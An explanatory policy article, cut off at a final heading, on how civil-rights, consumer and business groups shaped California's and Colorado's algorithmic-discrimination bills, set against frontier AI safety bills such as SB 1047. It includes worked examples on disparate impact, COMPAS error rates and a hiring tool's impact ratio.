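# Civil-rights groups and state AI bills: algorithmic discrimination before frontier AI safety

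## Two kinds of AI bill and the groups that lobby on them

Between 2023 and 2026, lawmakers in several US states introduced two different kinds of AI bill. Discrimination bills, such as California's AB 2930 and the Colorado AI Act, regulate software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. They aim to keep it from disadvantaging people because of race, sex, disability or another characteristic that civil-rights law protects. Frontier bills, such as California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, put safety duties on the companies that build the most advanced AI models. They aim to reduce catastrophic risk, the chance that a model contributes to mass casualties or very large damage, for example through weapons, cyberattacks or a loss of human control.

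Many civil-rights groups, counting racial-equity and algorithmic-justice organizations, lobbied on discrimination bills in those years, while few took a position on frontier bills. However, ACLU California Action and the Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed AB 2930, a discrimination bill, and some civil-rights groups endorsed frontier safety rules.

### What each kind of bill regulates

Discrimination bills cover AI systems based on how they are used. The version of AB 2930 that the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analyzed in July 2024 covered any AI system that made a consequential decision about a person or was a "substantial factor" in one, meaning that it could alter the outcome. A consequential decision was one with a legal, material or similarly significant effect on a person's access to things like housing, employment, education, financial services or government benefits.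 The bill applied regardless of the system's size or the cost of building it. Different statutes call such software an "automated decision tool", "ADMT" or a "high-risk AI system"; the general term is "automated decision system".

Frontier bills define their scope by characteristics of the model. *All Eyes on Sacramento*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary (Kohler, 2024), describes SB 1047 as covering models that cost more than $100 million to train, or $10 million to fine-tune (adapt with further training), and that also exceeded computing-power thresholds. Coverage did not depend on how a customer later used the model.

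Discrimination bills put duties on far more organizations than frontier safety bills do. They divide those duties between the developer, who builds the system, and the deployer, who uses it to make decisions about people. Deployers are employers, lenders, landlords, schools and, under AB 2930, local governments. A state like California has thousands of them, even though AB 2930 exempted those with fewer than 55 employees unless their tools had affected more than 999 people in the previous year. SB 1047, a frontier safety bill, would have applied to a handful of developers, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

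AB 2930 targeted algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as an automated tool contributing to unlawful discrimination, including "differential treatment or impacts" that disfavor a protected group. Its main requirement was that developers and deployers carry out an impact assessment, a documented review of a system's purpose, data, outputs and risk of discrimination, before releasing or using the system and every year afterwards. SB 1047 targeted "critical harms" such as mass-casualty events, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and the spread of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It would have required developers to publish a written safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor each year.

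Under AB 2930, the California Privacy Protection Agency could have imposed fines of up to $10,000 per violation, and the state's Civil Rights Department could have investigated complaints. That department, the Attorney General and local prosecutors could all have sued, with a penalty of $25,000 for each violation that involved algorithmic discrimination. SB 1047 in its final form left enforcement to the Attorney General.

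The two kinds of bill are compatible. If an employer bought a hiring tool that ran on a frontier model, a discrimination bill would cover the tool and a frontier bill would cover the model. Both kinds also rely on written assessments before release, and both the Colorado law and SB 1047 set a standard of "reasonable care". So a group that worked on only one kind was choosing where to put its effort.

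### Disparate impact

The legal idea behind discrimination bills, disparate impact, is much older than the software. HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) explains that it lets a plaintiff challenge a neutral-looking policy based on its effects, without direct evidence of intent. It is separate from intentional discrimination, such as when an employer turns applicants away because they are Black. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a case about a company that demanded a high-school diploma and certain test scores for jobs that did not require them.

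A policy with an unequal effect, or disparate impact, can still be lawful. In lending, it must be necessary to achieve legitimate business interests and have no less discriminatory alternative, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's *Disparate Impact Liability Is Top of Mind*. Disparate-impact theory suits software unusually well because it doesn't require proof of intent, and a program has none. A lender's model that never receives an applicant's race can still reject Black applicants more often, since addresses, schools and work histories can act as proxies for race.

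Federal agencies have been abandoning disparate-impact liability since 2025. President Trump's Executive Order 14281 declared it unconstitutional, although Baker Donelson notes that an executive order does not generally change the law. The Department of Justice (2025) then removed it from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers recipients of federal money. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped it in credit cases (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*, 2026). On June 9 the Justice Department argued in an opinion that federal employment guidelines are unconstitutional to the extent that they allow liability for effects alone. The departments of Transportation and Labor changed their own Title VI rules within weeks.

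Title VII, the employment part of the same act, still contains a disparate-impact framework. HR Law Watch notes that private plaintiffs can continue to use it, and that state and local laws allow such claims regardless of what the federal government does. *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (Hill, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss a private suit alleging that the company's AI tools discriminate against minority applicants. But as federal enforcement shrinks, protection against discrimination depends more on state law, and AB 2930 had tied its definition of unlawful discrimination to California's civil-rights statutes as well as to federal ones.

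### How a system learns to discriminate: Amazon and COMPAS

Supporters of discrimination bills repeatedly cite two cases. The first is a hiring tool that Amazon began building in 2014. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on accounts from five people familiar with the project, describes how a team in Edinburgh built 500 models for particular jobs and locations. The team trained them on résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. The software rated candidates from one to five stars. It marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and it favored verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

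Amazon's hiring tool favored men, though nobody had programmed it to. Goodman explains in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), that a tool that looks for résumés resembling those in its training data will reproduce the makeup of the existing workforce. Amazon's engineers neutralized the terms they had found, but could not be sure that the models would not sort candidates in other ways that had the same effect.

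The company disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the tool also recommended unqualified people almost at random. Amazon maintained that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The case is therefore good evidence of how bias gets into a model, but weak evidence of harm to actual applicants. Dastin also quoted critics, including Goodman, who said that rejected candidates can hardly sue over software if they never learn that an employer used it. Discrimination bills include notice requirements for this reason.

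COMPAS, the other case, affected real people. The company Northpointe sold the software to courts, which used it to score defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Reporters at the news organization ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and compared them with arrests over the following two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the results for 7,214 defendants, counting every score above "low" as higher risk. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants had received a higher-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants had received a low-risk score.

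Northpointe replied that its score was fair by another measure, because similar proportions of Black and white defendants with higher-risk scores reoffended. The proportions were also similar in ProPublica's own figures, at 63 percent for Black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why both findings could hold at once. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends and PPV the share of its higher-risk members who do. Let FPR be the share of non-reoffenders with a wrong higher-risk score, and FNR the share of reoffenders with a wrong low-risk score. Then, for any group,

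FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If a score has the same positive predictive value (PPV) in two groups but the groups reoffend at different rates, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups. In the Broward data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. Suppose a score had a PPV of 60 percent and a false negative rate of 35 percent in both groups. It would wrongly flag 45 percent of the Black defendants who do not reoffend and 28 percent of the white ones. So no cutoff can satisfy both Northpointe's definition of fairness (equal PPV) and ProPublica's (equal error rates). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore concludes that both sides were right.

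The Broward data, however, record arrests, not crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that rearrest figures magnify racial disparities instead of measuring actual risk. Using causal methods, they found racial bias in the COMPAS dataset and found that COMPAS-type regression models made it worse. They also dispute the common view that fairness constraints must reduce accuracy, and with it public safety, because a loss of accuracy measured against biased data may not be a real loss. Chouldechova's algebra still holds, since it applies to any set of figures, but it is unclear how much of the gap between 51 and 39 percent reflects behavior and how much reflects policing.

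A legislature that orders companies to test for discrimination runs into the same problem. AB 2930 required an analysis of the risk, but the California Senate Judiciary Committee's list of what the analysis had to contain includes no particular statistical measure, so a tool like COMPAS could do well on one reasonable test and badly on another. A coalition that included Consumer Reports also described ProPublica's finding too broadly. It wrote to the committee that recidivism models wrongly predict Black defendants to be twice as likely to reoffend as white defendants, but ProPublica's ratio compared wrong scores only among people who did not reoffend.

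### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The template for discrimination bills was the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the Biden White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy published on October 4, 2022. The *Blueprint* sets out five principles without legal force: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation when a system affects someone, and a human alternative where appropriate.

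AB 2930 turned most of the Blueprint's principles into duties. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) wrote that the bill's provisions derived from the Blueprint. It matched impact assessments to the principle on safety and effectiveness, a governance program and a ban on discriminatory tools to the one on discrimination, and advance notice to the one on explanation. For the principle on human alternatives, the bill let people ask for another process, but only where software alone made the decision and an alternative was technically feasible. The committee did not list data privacy among the applicable principles.

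Each principle is written from the point of view of a person affected by a system. SB 1047 drew on a different document from the same administration, adapting its computing thresholds from Biden's executive order on AI.

### The organizations

The national civil-rights bodies work mainly through lawsuits and federal lobbying. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights lobbies Congress and federal agencies for a coalition of more than 200 organizations. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund, which Thurgood Marshall founded in 1940 and which has long been independent of the NAACP, brings civil-rights cases. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law also brings cases, with help from private law firms. In 2023 it published a model bill, the Online Civil Rights Act. The ACLU also works on free speech and privacy, and it lobbies in the states through its affiliates, including ACLU California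 Action in Sacramento.

Much of the evidence and vocabulary comes from a few research and advocacy institutes. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in 2021 after leaving Google. The AI Now Institute studies the power and accountability of AI companies. Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League grew out of tests showing that commercial face-analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

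State equity groups write a large share of the letters on individual bills. In California they include TechEquity, which works on the technology industry's effects on housing and jobs, and the Greenlining Institute, whose name is a reversal of "redlining", banks' refusal to lend in minority neighborhoods. Another, Equal Rights Advocates, focuses on sex discrimination at work and in schools. All three backed the July 2024 version of AB 2930.

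Privacy and consumer organizations often join civil-rights groups in lobbying on these bills. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) work on technology policy in Washington, Consumer Reports combines product testing with advocacy, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) defends civil liberties online. They sometimes disagree. For example, CDT and Consumer Reports supported AB 2930, but EFF opposed it.

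### Registered positions and missing names

In California, an organization states its official position on a bill by writing to the committee that is about to hear it. Committee staff sort the letters into support, support if amended, oppose unless amended and oppose, and list the organizations' names at the end of their analysis. Organizations in the two middle categories are offering to negotiate. Because a bill changes as it moves through several committees, an organization can change its position within a single year. Equal Rights Advocates, the Greenlining Institute and CDT all asked for amendments to AB 2930 in April 2024 and supported it outright by July.

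These lists are incomplete. Microsoft and the software company Workday appear as supporters of AB 2930 in the Assembly committee's April lists, and the California Chamber of Commerce appears as an opponent, but all three are missing from the Senate committee's July lists. The California Nurses Association is also missing from the July lists, although the same document describes its letter asking for amendments. TechEquity appears in April under the name of its lobbying arm, TechEquity Action, and in July as TechEquity Collaborative, so a search for one name would miss the other.

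A group's absence from even a perfect list would be hard to interpret. California legislators introduce about two thousand bills a year, and an organization with a few policy staff writes about the ones closest to its mission. Federal tax law limits how much lobbying a charity may do. A group may also talk to a bill's author privately, or have no settled view. A civil-rights group's absence from the lists on SB 1047 is therefore at most a clue to its priorities. Counting it as an opponent requires a letter, statement or testimony in which it opposed the bill.

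## California's AB 2930: what it required and how civil-rights groups bargained over it

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat from San Ramon who chaired the California Assembly's privacy committee, introduced AB 2930 on February 15, 2024. Two similar bills had already failed. Another Assembly member's bill to make companies test automated decision systems for bias died in the privacy committee in 2020. Bauer-Kahan's AB 331 passed two policy committees in 2023, but the Assembly Appropriations Committee held it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. AB 2930 passed the Assembly 50 to 14 and reached the Senate floor. Along the way, most of the civil-rights, consumer and labor groups that had asked for changes came to support it.

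### What the June 2024 version required

The bill was close to its strongest in the version of June 24, 2024, which the Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed for a hearing on July 2. That version required a developer to write an impact assessment before offering a tool to customers. The assessment had to analyze the risk of discrimination, describe what the developer had done to reduce that risk, and explain how it had checked that the tool was valid, meaning that the tool measured what it was supposed to measure. The developer then had to tell each deployer the results, the tool's known limitations, and the type of data used to train it.

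A deployer had to write its own assessment listing the personal attributes the tool measured, explaining how they were relevant to the decision, and considering whether a less discriminatory method would work. However, a deployer could skip this if it used the tool unmodified and for the purpose the developer intended, and if the developer had done its own assessment and handed over the documents. Many employers that bought off-the-shelf hiring software would probably have qualified for this exemption.

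If an assessment identified a "reasonable risk" of algorithmic discrimination, the deployer could not use the tool until it had mitigated the risk. A developer could not release a tool that posed such a risk under conditions likely to occur in California. The February text had only banned deployers from using tools that actually discriminated, so the June version applied the ban earlier, before anyone had been harmed. But the company that wanted to sell or use the tool wrote the assessment, so it judged for itself whether there was a reasonable risk.

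The bill required a deployer to tell people, before making a decision about them, that it was using a tool, which personal characteristics the tool would assess, and how these would affect the decision. The deployer also had to give them a summary of the latest impact assessment. After the decision, it had to explain the main factors behind it and the tool's role, and give them a chance to correct wrong data.

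The right to an alternative process was narrower, covering only decisions that software made alone. If software automatically rejected a rental applicant, the landlord would have had to offer an alternative where feasible, but not if staff looked at the software's score before rejecting the applicant.

AB 2930 required each company to have at least one employee run a program for managing discrimination risks. That employee had authority to raise concerns, which the company had to investigate. State agencies had to list the tools they already used and had until 2031 to comply in full.

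Only public bodies could enforce the bill. They had to give a company 45 days' notice of an alleged violation, and a company that fixed the problem in that time could avoid an injunction.

### A worked example: a hiring tool

Suppose an employer with 300 staff uses a résumé-screening tool that passes 100 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women on to an interview. The selection rates are 50 percent and 30 percent. The impact ratio, which is the lower rate divided by the higher one, is

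(60 / 200) / (100 / 200) = 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6.

Employers commonly compare this ratio with four-fifths, or 0.8, a threshold from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, a lower ratio is generally treated as evidence of adverse impact. This tool would have had to pass 80 women to reach 0.8. AB 2930 did not include this threshold or any other numerical one.

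The ratio also doesn't account for sample size. If the tool were equally likely to pass a man or a woman, a gap this wide among 400 applicants would occur by chance roughly once in 20,000 hiring rounds. With 10 of 20 men and 6 of 20 women passing, the ratio would still be 0.6, but a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about one time in four. A careful impact assessment would have included the number of applicants as well as the ratio.

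If the developer found the gap in its own testing and judged it a reasonable risk of discrimination, it would have had to fix the tool before selling it, for instance by stopping the software from marking down career breaks. If the employer found the gap in its own assessment, it would have had to stop using the tool until it had dealt with the risk. An employer that relied on the developer's assessment would have had no specific duty to calculate the ratio for its own applicants, but it would still have had to manage foreseeable risks and would have been barred from using a tool in a way that resulted in unlawful discrimination.

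A ratio of 0.6 would not by itself have proved a violation, since the employer could have argued that the tool measured something necessary for the job.

A woman the tool rejected would have received the notice and the explanation, and could have corrected her data. She could not have demanded another process if a recruiter had also weighed her application. She could not have sued under AB 2930, but she could have complained to the state's Civil Rights Department and would have kept her right to sue under existing employment law.

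Each violation would have carried a $25,000 penalty, so the total would have depended on how a court counted violations. If the tool had passed women at the same rate as men, 40 more women would have reached an interview. The penalty would have been $25,000 if the court counted the tool's use as one violation, or $1 million if it counted each of those 40 women separately. The Senate committee described a counting rule only for the separate administrative fine, which treated each day of using a tool without submitting a required assessment as a new violation.

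### The lost right to sue, and the role of Microsoft and Workday

Under AB 331, the 2023 bill, the rejected woman could have sued the employer herself. AB 2930 dropped this private right of action and left civil suits to public prosecutors. AB 331 had also required companies to send every impact assessment to the Civil Rights Department within 60 days and let the department share them with other state bodies. AB 2930 as introduced required companies to provide an assessment only on request and did not let the department share it. The Assembly committee wrote that it was unclear how prosecutors were supposed to support a discrimination claim.

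Between the two bills, Bauer-Kahan worked with Microsoft and Workday on a new version, according to Pluribus News' *Calif. lawmakers push competing AI anti-discrimination measures*. Both companies endorsed it in early 2024. Microsoft told the Assembly committee that some organizations would not adopt responsible practices voluntarily, and that the bill's impact assessments matched Microsoft's internal framework. Workday, which sells hiring software, called a "wait and see" approach unworkable and warned that bills meant to solve every AI problem at once tend to fail.

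Critics were suspicious of the companies' role. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, wrote in *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* that AB 2930 appeared to have been drafted at first with input from companies such as Workday, which had circulated a confidential model bill to lawmakers across the country. A company that sells hiring tools has an obvious interest in a law that requires paperwork but gives applicants no right to sue, and Workday has since had to defend its own tools against a private discrimination suit. But neither Consumer Watchdog nor Pluribus News showed that the companies wrote any particular clause or caused the bill to lose its private right of action.

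### The coalition's five demands

On April 3, 2024, 15 worker, consumer and civil-rights organizations told Bauer-Kahan that they would support the bill if she amended it. The groups included Equal Rights Advocates, the Greenlining Institute, the Center on Race and Digital Justice and two unions, SEIU California and the California Nurses Association. They made five main demands in their letter, Consumer Reports' *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024).

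The coalition's first demand was a wider definition of the tools the bill covered. As introduced, AB 2930 covered a tool only if someone had specifically developed and marketed it, or specifically modified it, to make a decision or be a "controlling factor" in one. The coalition argued that a developer could escape the bill by putting a disclaimer in its marketing, and a deployer by having a person rubber-stamp the tool's recommendations. It cited research showing that few companies had published audits or notices under New York City's law on AI in hiring, which had a similar limit. It proposed "contributing factor" instead, and its demand was largely met. Bauer-Kahan chose "substantial factor" because she did not want to cover algorithms too minor to change an outcome, and by June she had also deleted the wording about development and marketing.

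The coalition's second demand was that the bill cover recruitment and hiring but not the management of existing workers. The coalition wrote that software that sets schedules or disciplines staff can cause many harms besides discrimination, and that lawmakers should develop separate rules for it with unions. Bauer-Kahan did not agree. The July 3 version still covered pay, promotion, termination and automated task allocation, according to *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation* (Mahoney, 2024), a memo to the board of the California Privacy Protection Agency.

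Third, the coalition asked for better notices and explanations. The original bill required only a notice before the decision, with a vague "plain language description" of the tool. The June version added most of what the coalition wanted, including an explanation after the decision and a right to correct data. The right to an alternative process still did not cover decisions in which a person played some part.

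In its fourth demand, on impact assessments, the coalition asked for independent auditors, because companies that audit themselves have a conflict of interest, but did not get them. It also wanted assessments to cover every form of discrimination and companies to mitigate the risks they found. It argued that the original text required checks only for disparate impact, and so could miss intentional discrimination, proxies for protected traits and barriers to disabled people. The June version largely met this part of the demand by defining algorithmic discrimination to include differential treatment, requiring deployers to consider accommodations for limits on accessibility, and adding the ban on using a tool before mitigating a risk.

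Finally, the coalition asked Bauer-Kahan to strengthen enforcement by restoring the private right of action and removing the period for fixing violations. It argued that public attorneys did not have the resources to enforce such a broad bill alone, and that a similar period in California's consumer privacy law had delayed enforcement so much that the state brought one action in four years. Bauer-Kahan made neither change, but she let the Civil Rights Department bring suits and share assessments with prosecutors, and added a clause preserving people's rights under other laws.

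The Assembly committee said the April amendments responded to the demands on definitions, notice and enforcement, but the coalition did not support the bill until the June amendments. Consumer Reports then announced that it and other groups had switched to supporting the bill, but said the bill should still be stronger. Twelve of the 15 organizations are on the Senate committee's July list of supporters. The California Nurses Association still wanted existing workers removed from the bill. SEIU California and Oakland Privacy are on neither the support nor the opposition list.

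These groups therefore accepted a bill without the private right of action or independent audits. In return, they gained a broader definition, more information for the people affected, and a ban that applied before harm occurred. A rejected applicant would have known much more about the tool but would still have depended on a public agency to enforce the bill.

### What business groups won

Business groups also gained from the amendments. The original bill exempted most deployers with fewer than 25 employees. The June version raised the threshold to 55 and exempted impact assessments submitted to the privacy agency from California's Public Records Act. Trade associations had asked for the records exemption because they feared the assessments would be used in lawsuits. The coalition had opposed such special protections. But following Colorado's new law, Bauer-Kahan agreed that companies would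 have to disclose when they were withholding information as a trade secret.

The most important legal change to the bill was in its definition of algorithmic discrimination, which originally covered "unjustified differential treatment or impacts". Google argued that this created a new kind of discrimination with no clear limits, so that the same act could be legal for a human decision-maker but illegal for software. It asked to replace "unjustified" with "unlawful". The June version used "unlawful discrimination", which tied the bill to existing civil-rights law. Google had also asked that the definition cover a tool only if it "results in" discrimination, but the bill kept the broader phrase "contributes to".

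These concessions did not end business opposition. Insurers, banks and health-care companies wanted exemptions for their industries, arguing that other laws already regulated them. The Senate committee noted that the bill was meant to add to existing law, and that complying with it would not be relevant to a case under another anti-discrimination statute.

### Why EFF and ACLU California Action opposed the bill

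The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to the bill's breadth, telling the Assembly committee that AB 2930 offered a "one-size-fits all" solution to a problem too complex for a single set of standards. It wrote that there might be common principles for evaluating automated decision systems, but that applying them "depends heavily on context".

One of the committee's examples in support of the bill also illustrates EFF's concern. Doctors used a tool developed in 2007 to predict whether a woman could safely give birth vaginally after a cesarean. A 2017 study found that it predicted lower chances of success for Black and Latino patients than for white ones, and the committee wrote that doctors performed more cesareans on them as a result. Checking this tool means comparing its predictions with medical outcomes. A hiring tool needs a different analysis, starting with the share of each group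 that it passes. Yet AB 2930 would have put both under the same rules, along with tools used in lending, school discipline and parole.

Supporters could reply that the bill mainly set a procedure. It required companies to examine their tools and mitigate discrimination, but let them choose methods suited to the field. This reply only partly answers EFF's objection, because companies that choose their own methods can more easily pick a test that favors them.

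EFF does not oppose all rules on automated decisions. Its review of the legislative session, *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento* (Alajaji, 2026), counted two narrower laws on workplace software and surveillance as wins.

ACLU California Action's reasons for opposing the bill are much less clear. The Senate committee listed it as an opponent in July 2024 but did not quote or summarize its position. As a civil-liberties group, it might have shared the coalition's complaints about enforcement and secrecy, but no known letter or testimony from it shows that it did. It was listed alongside Google and the insurers, but that does not mean it agreed with them.

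### The August cuts

The bill's enforcement was still unsettled in July. The Civil Rights Department lacked the staff to hold administrative hearings, so Bauer-Kahan had given the California Privacy Protection Agency the power to impose administrative fines. But that agency was writing its own rules on automated decisions, and Mahoney, its deputy director for policy and legislation, warned that overlapping requirements would confuse businesses. Mahoney recommended that the agency's board support AB 2930 only if lawmakers gave the agency more power to enforce it, allowed it to write regulations under parts of the bill, and extended the right to an alternative process to cover decisions in which a tool was a substantial factor.

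In August the Senate Appropriations Committee narrowed the bill to employment, Consumer Watchdog reported, dropping housing, health care and financial services. The committee also removed state and local agencies from the bill's coverage and took away the attorney general's power to enforce it. The coalition had asked for narrower coverage in employment, the one area that remained. The amended bill offered little to groups that had supported it because of its effects on tenants, borrowers or patients.

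The final text, dated August 28, made the Civil Rights Department the only enforcer and kept the $25,000 penalty, according to CalMatters' *AB 2930*, a legislative tracking page. Trade associations had also wanted a single enforcer, but they had asked for the attorney general. On August 31, the last day of the session, the Senate moved the bill to its inactive file at the request of Senator Thomas Umberg, who chaired the Judiciary Committee. The legislative record does not include a reason for the move, and the bill died without a vote of the full Senate.

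### AB 1018 and its rival, SB 420

Bauer-Kahan tried again in 2025 with AB 1018, working with labor and consumer groups instead of Microsoft and Workday. The bill's official sponsors were SEIU California and TechEquity Action, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025). SEIU California had not been listed as a supporter of AB 2930 in July 2024.

AB 1018 began as a stronger bill than AB 2930. It covered tools used to "make or facilitate" a consequential decision in housing, health care, education, finance and other areas as well as employment. It required developers to test their tools for accuracy and discrimination. It also required third-party auditors to check compliance, as the coalition had wanted in 2024, and let people opt out of a tool's use or appeal its decisions.

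State Senator Steve Padilla's SB 420, also introduced in 2025, was narrower. Pluribus News reported that it would have required disclosure and a chance to appeal, and would have let companies avoid penalties by correcting some violations. TechEquity, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Consumer Reports and others opposed it unless Padilla amended it, because they thought its wording could accidentally exempt many high-risk tools. Consumer and civil-rights advocates thus preferred one bill over the other. The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups opposed both, arguing that existing anti-discrimination law already covered AI.

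AB 1018 passed the Assembly 50 to 16 in June 2025 and cleared two Senate committees. By then, amendments had begun to weaken it, and before the year's session ended it had lost the right to opt out and the third-party audits. On September 12, Bauer-Kahan postponed the bill until 2026 to allow more talks with Governor Gavin Newsom and more than 70 opponents, CalMatters (2025) reported. The tech industry's concerns helped to stop it, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025). In her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025), Bauer-Kahan said the pause was not a retreat, and Samantha Gordon of TechEquity said the scale of industry opposition to such basic rights showed why the bill was needed.

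The bill returned to the Senate floor in August 2026 in a much weaker form. CalMatters' tracking page *AB 1018* shows that the last amendments removed the requirement for impact assessments. Developers mainly had to give deployers instructions and technical information. Only the attorney general could sue, for up to $25,000 per violation. Until 2030, the attorney general would usually have to give a company 60 days to fix a problem before suing.

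The bill would still have given people some rights. Deployers would have had to tell people that they were using an automated decision system and, after an unfavorable decision, explain the system's role and how to request more information. Deployers with more than 25 employees would also have had to let people correct their data and appeal. In the hiring example, a rejected woman could have asked the employer to reconsider. But the bill no longer required the developer or the employer to test the tool for discrimination, so perhaps no one would have discovered that it passed women at 60 percent of the men's rate.

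The Senate made its last amendments on August 28 and had the bill ready for a final vote on August 30, according to the legislative tracking site FastDemocracy. It did not pass before the session ended. The California Hospital Association, which opposed the bill, lists it as dead in its *Bill Tracker*.

SB 420 had passed the Senate by mid-2025 and was pending in two Assembly committees, one chaired by Bauer-Kahan. What happened to it there is less clear, but it died if it had not passed both houses by the end of the 2026 session.

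Newsom did sign a narrower workplace bill, SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act of 2026, which labor groups had championed. It prohibits employers from relying only on an automated decision system to discipline or fire someone, as Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) explained in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* while the bill awaited signature. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the output, and the employer must notify the worker. SB 947 addresses the management of existing workers separately, as the coalition had proposed in 2024. Its rules on discipline and firing do not protect job applicants.

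## The Colorado AI Act, from passage to replacement

While AB 2930 was moving through California's committees, Colorado passed its own discrimination bill, SB 24-205, known as the Colorado AI Act. It was introduced in the state Senate on April 10, 2024, and the House passed it four weeks later by 41 votes to 22, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it on May 17. No other state had such a broad law on automated decisions, but Colorado never enforced it. Lawmakers postponed it, and xAI and the federal government challenged it in court. In May 2026, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which requires companies to explain automated decisions but not to check them for bias.

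### A duty of reasonable care

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered "high-risk" AI systems, those that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. A system was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome. The act applied to decisions about education, jobs, lending, government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services.

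Developers and deployers both had to use "reasonable care" to protect Coloradans from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The act defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact, so it covered disparate impact as well as intentional discrimination. Because the duty concerned a company's precautions, a deployer whose tool turned out to discriminate would not necessarily have broken the act if it had tested the tool properly and had no reason to expect the problem.

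"Reasonable care" is a vague standard, so the act also listed specific duties. If the attorney general sued a company that had performed all of them, the court would have presumed that the company had used reasonable care. To win, the attorney general would have had to rebut that presumption with evidence that the company had been careless anyway. The presumption would not have applied to suits under other laws, such as a job applicant's discrimination suit against an employer.

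A developer had to give deployers a summary of the training data, a description of the system's known limitations, and an account of how it had tested for and tried to reduce discrimination. It also had to publish a statement about the high-risk systems it offered and how it managed their risks. If its own testing showed that a system had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every deployer it knew of.

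The act required a deployer to have a risk-management program, which could be modeled on the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary framework. The deployer had to complete an impact assessment every year and after any major modification, and check annually that the system was not causing discrimination. If the deployer found discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general. It also had to notify people before making a decision about them. If the decision went against them, the deployer had to give the main reasons, let them correct wrong data, and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

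Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the risk program and the impact assessment if they used the system as its developer intended, did not train it on their own data, and passed on the developer's assessment. They still had to meet the duty of care and provide the notices.

These duties went further than those in AB 2930. Under Colorado's act, the employer with 300 staff in the earlier hiring example could not have relied on the developer's assessment. It would have needed its own assessment and an annual review, and would have had to report any discrimination it found. But like AB 2930, the act set no numerical threshold for discrimination.

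Only the attorney general could enforce the act, and individuals could not sue over violations. A company had a defense if it found and fixed a violation through user feedback, internal review or adversarial testing, and otherwise followed a recognized risk framework.

### Reservations and delay

The Colorado legislature's page on SB 24-205 lists amendments and votes but not the civil-rights, consumer and labor groups that backed the act, unlike California's committee analyses, which record organizations' positions. Supporters argued that the act would help people understand when companies were using AI in important decisions, the Denver radio station KYGO reported. The act had no private right of action and did not require independent audits, two weaknesses that the California coalition had criticized in AB 2930 that April.

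Governor Polis signed the act but objected to its "complex compliance regime", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI* reports that he urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" the act before it took effect. He also formed a working group to propose changes. Attempts to amend the act failed in the regular session of 2025 and in a special session that Polis called partly for that purpose. Lawmakers instead postponed the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

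Polis also supported a Republican effort in Congress to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which would have been a form of preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Hundreds of public-interest organizations opposed the moratorium, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), and so did 40 attorneys general, including Colorado's Phil Weiser. But Weiser, who was responsible for enforcing the AI Act, was skeptical of it too, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

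### The federal turn against disparate impact

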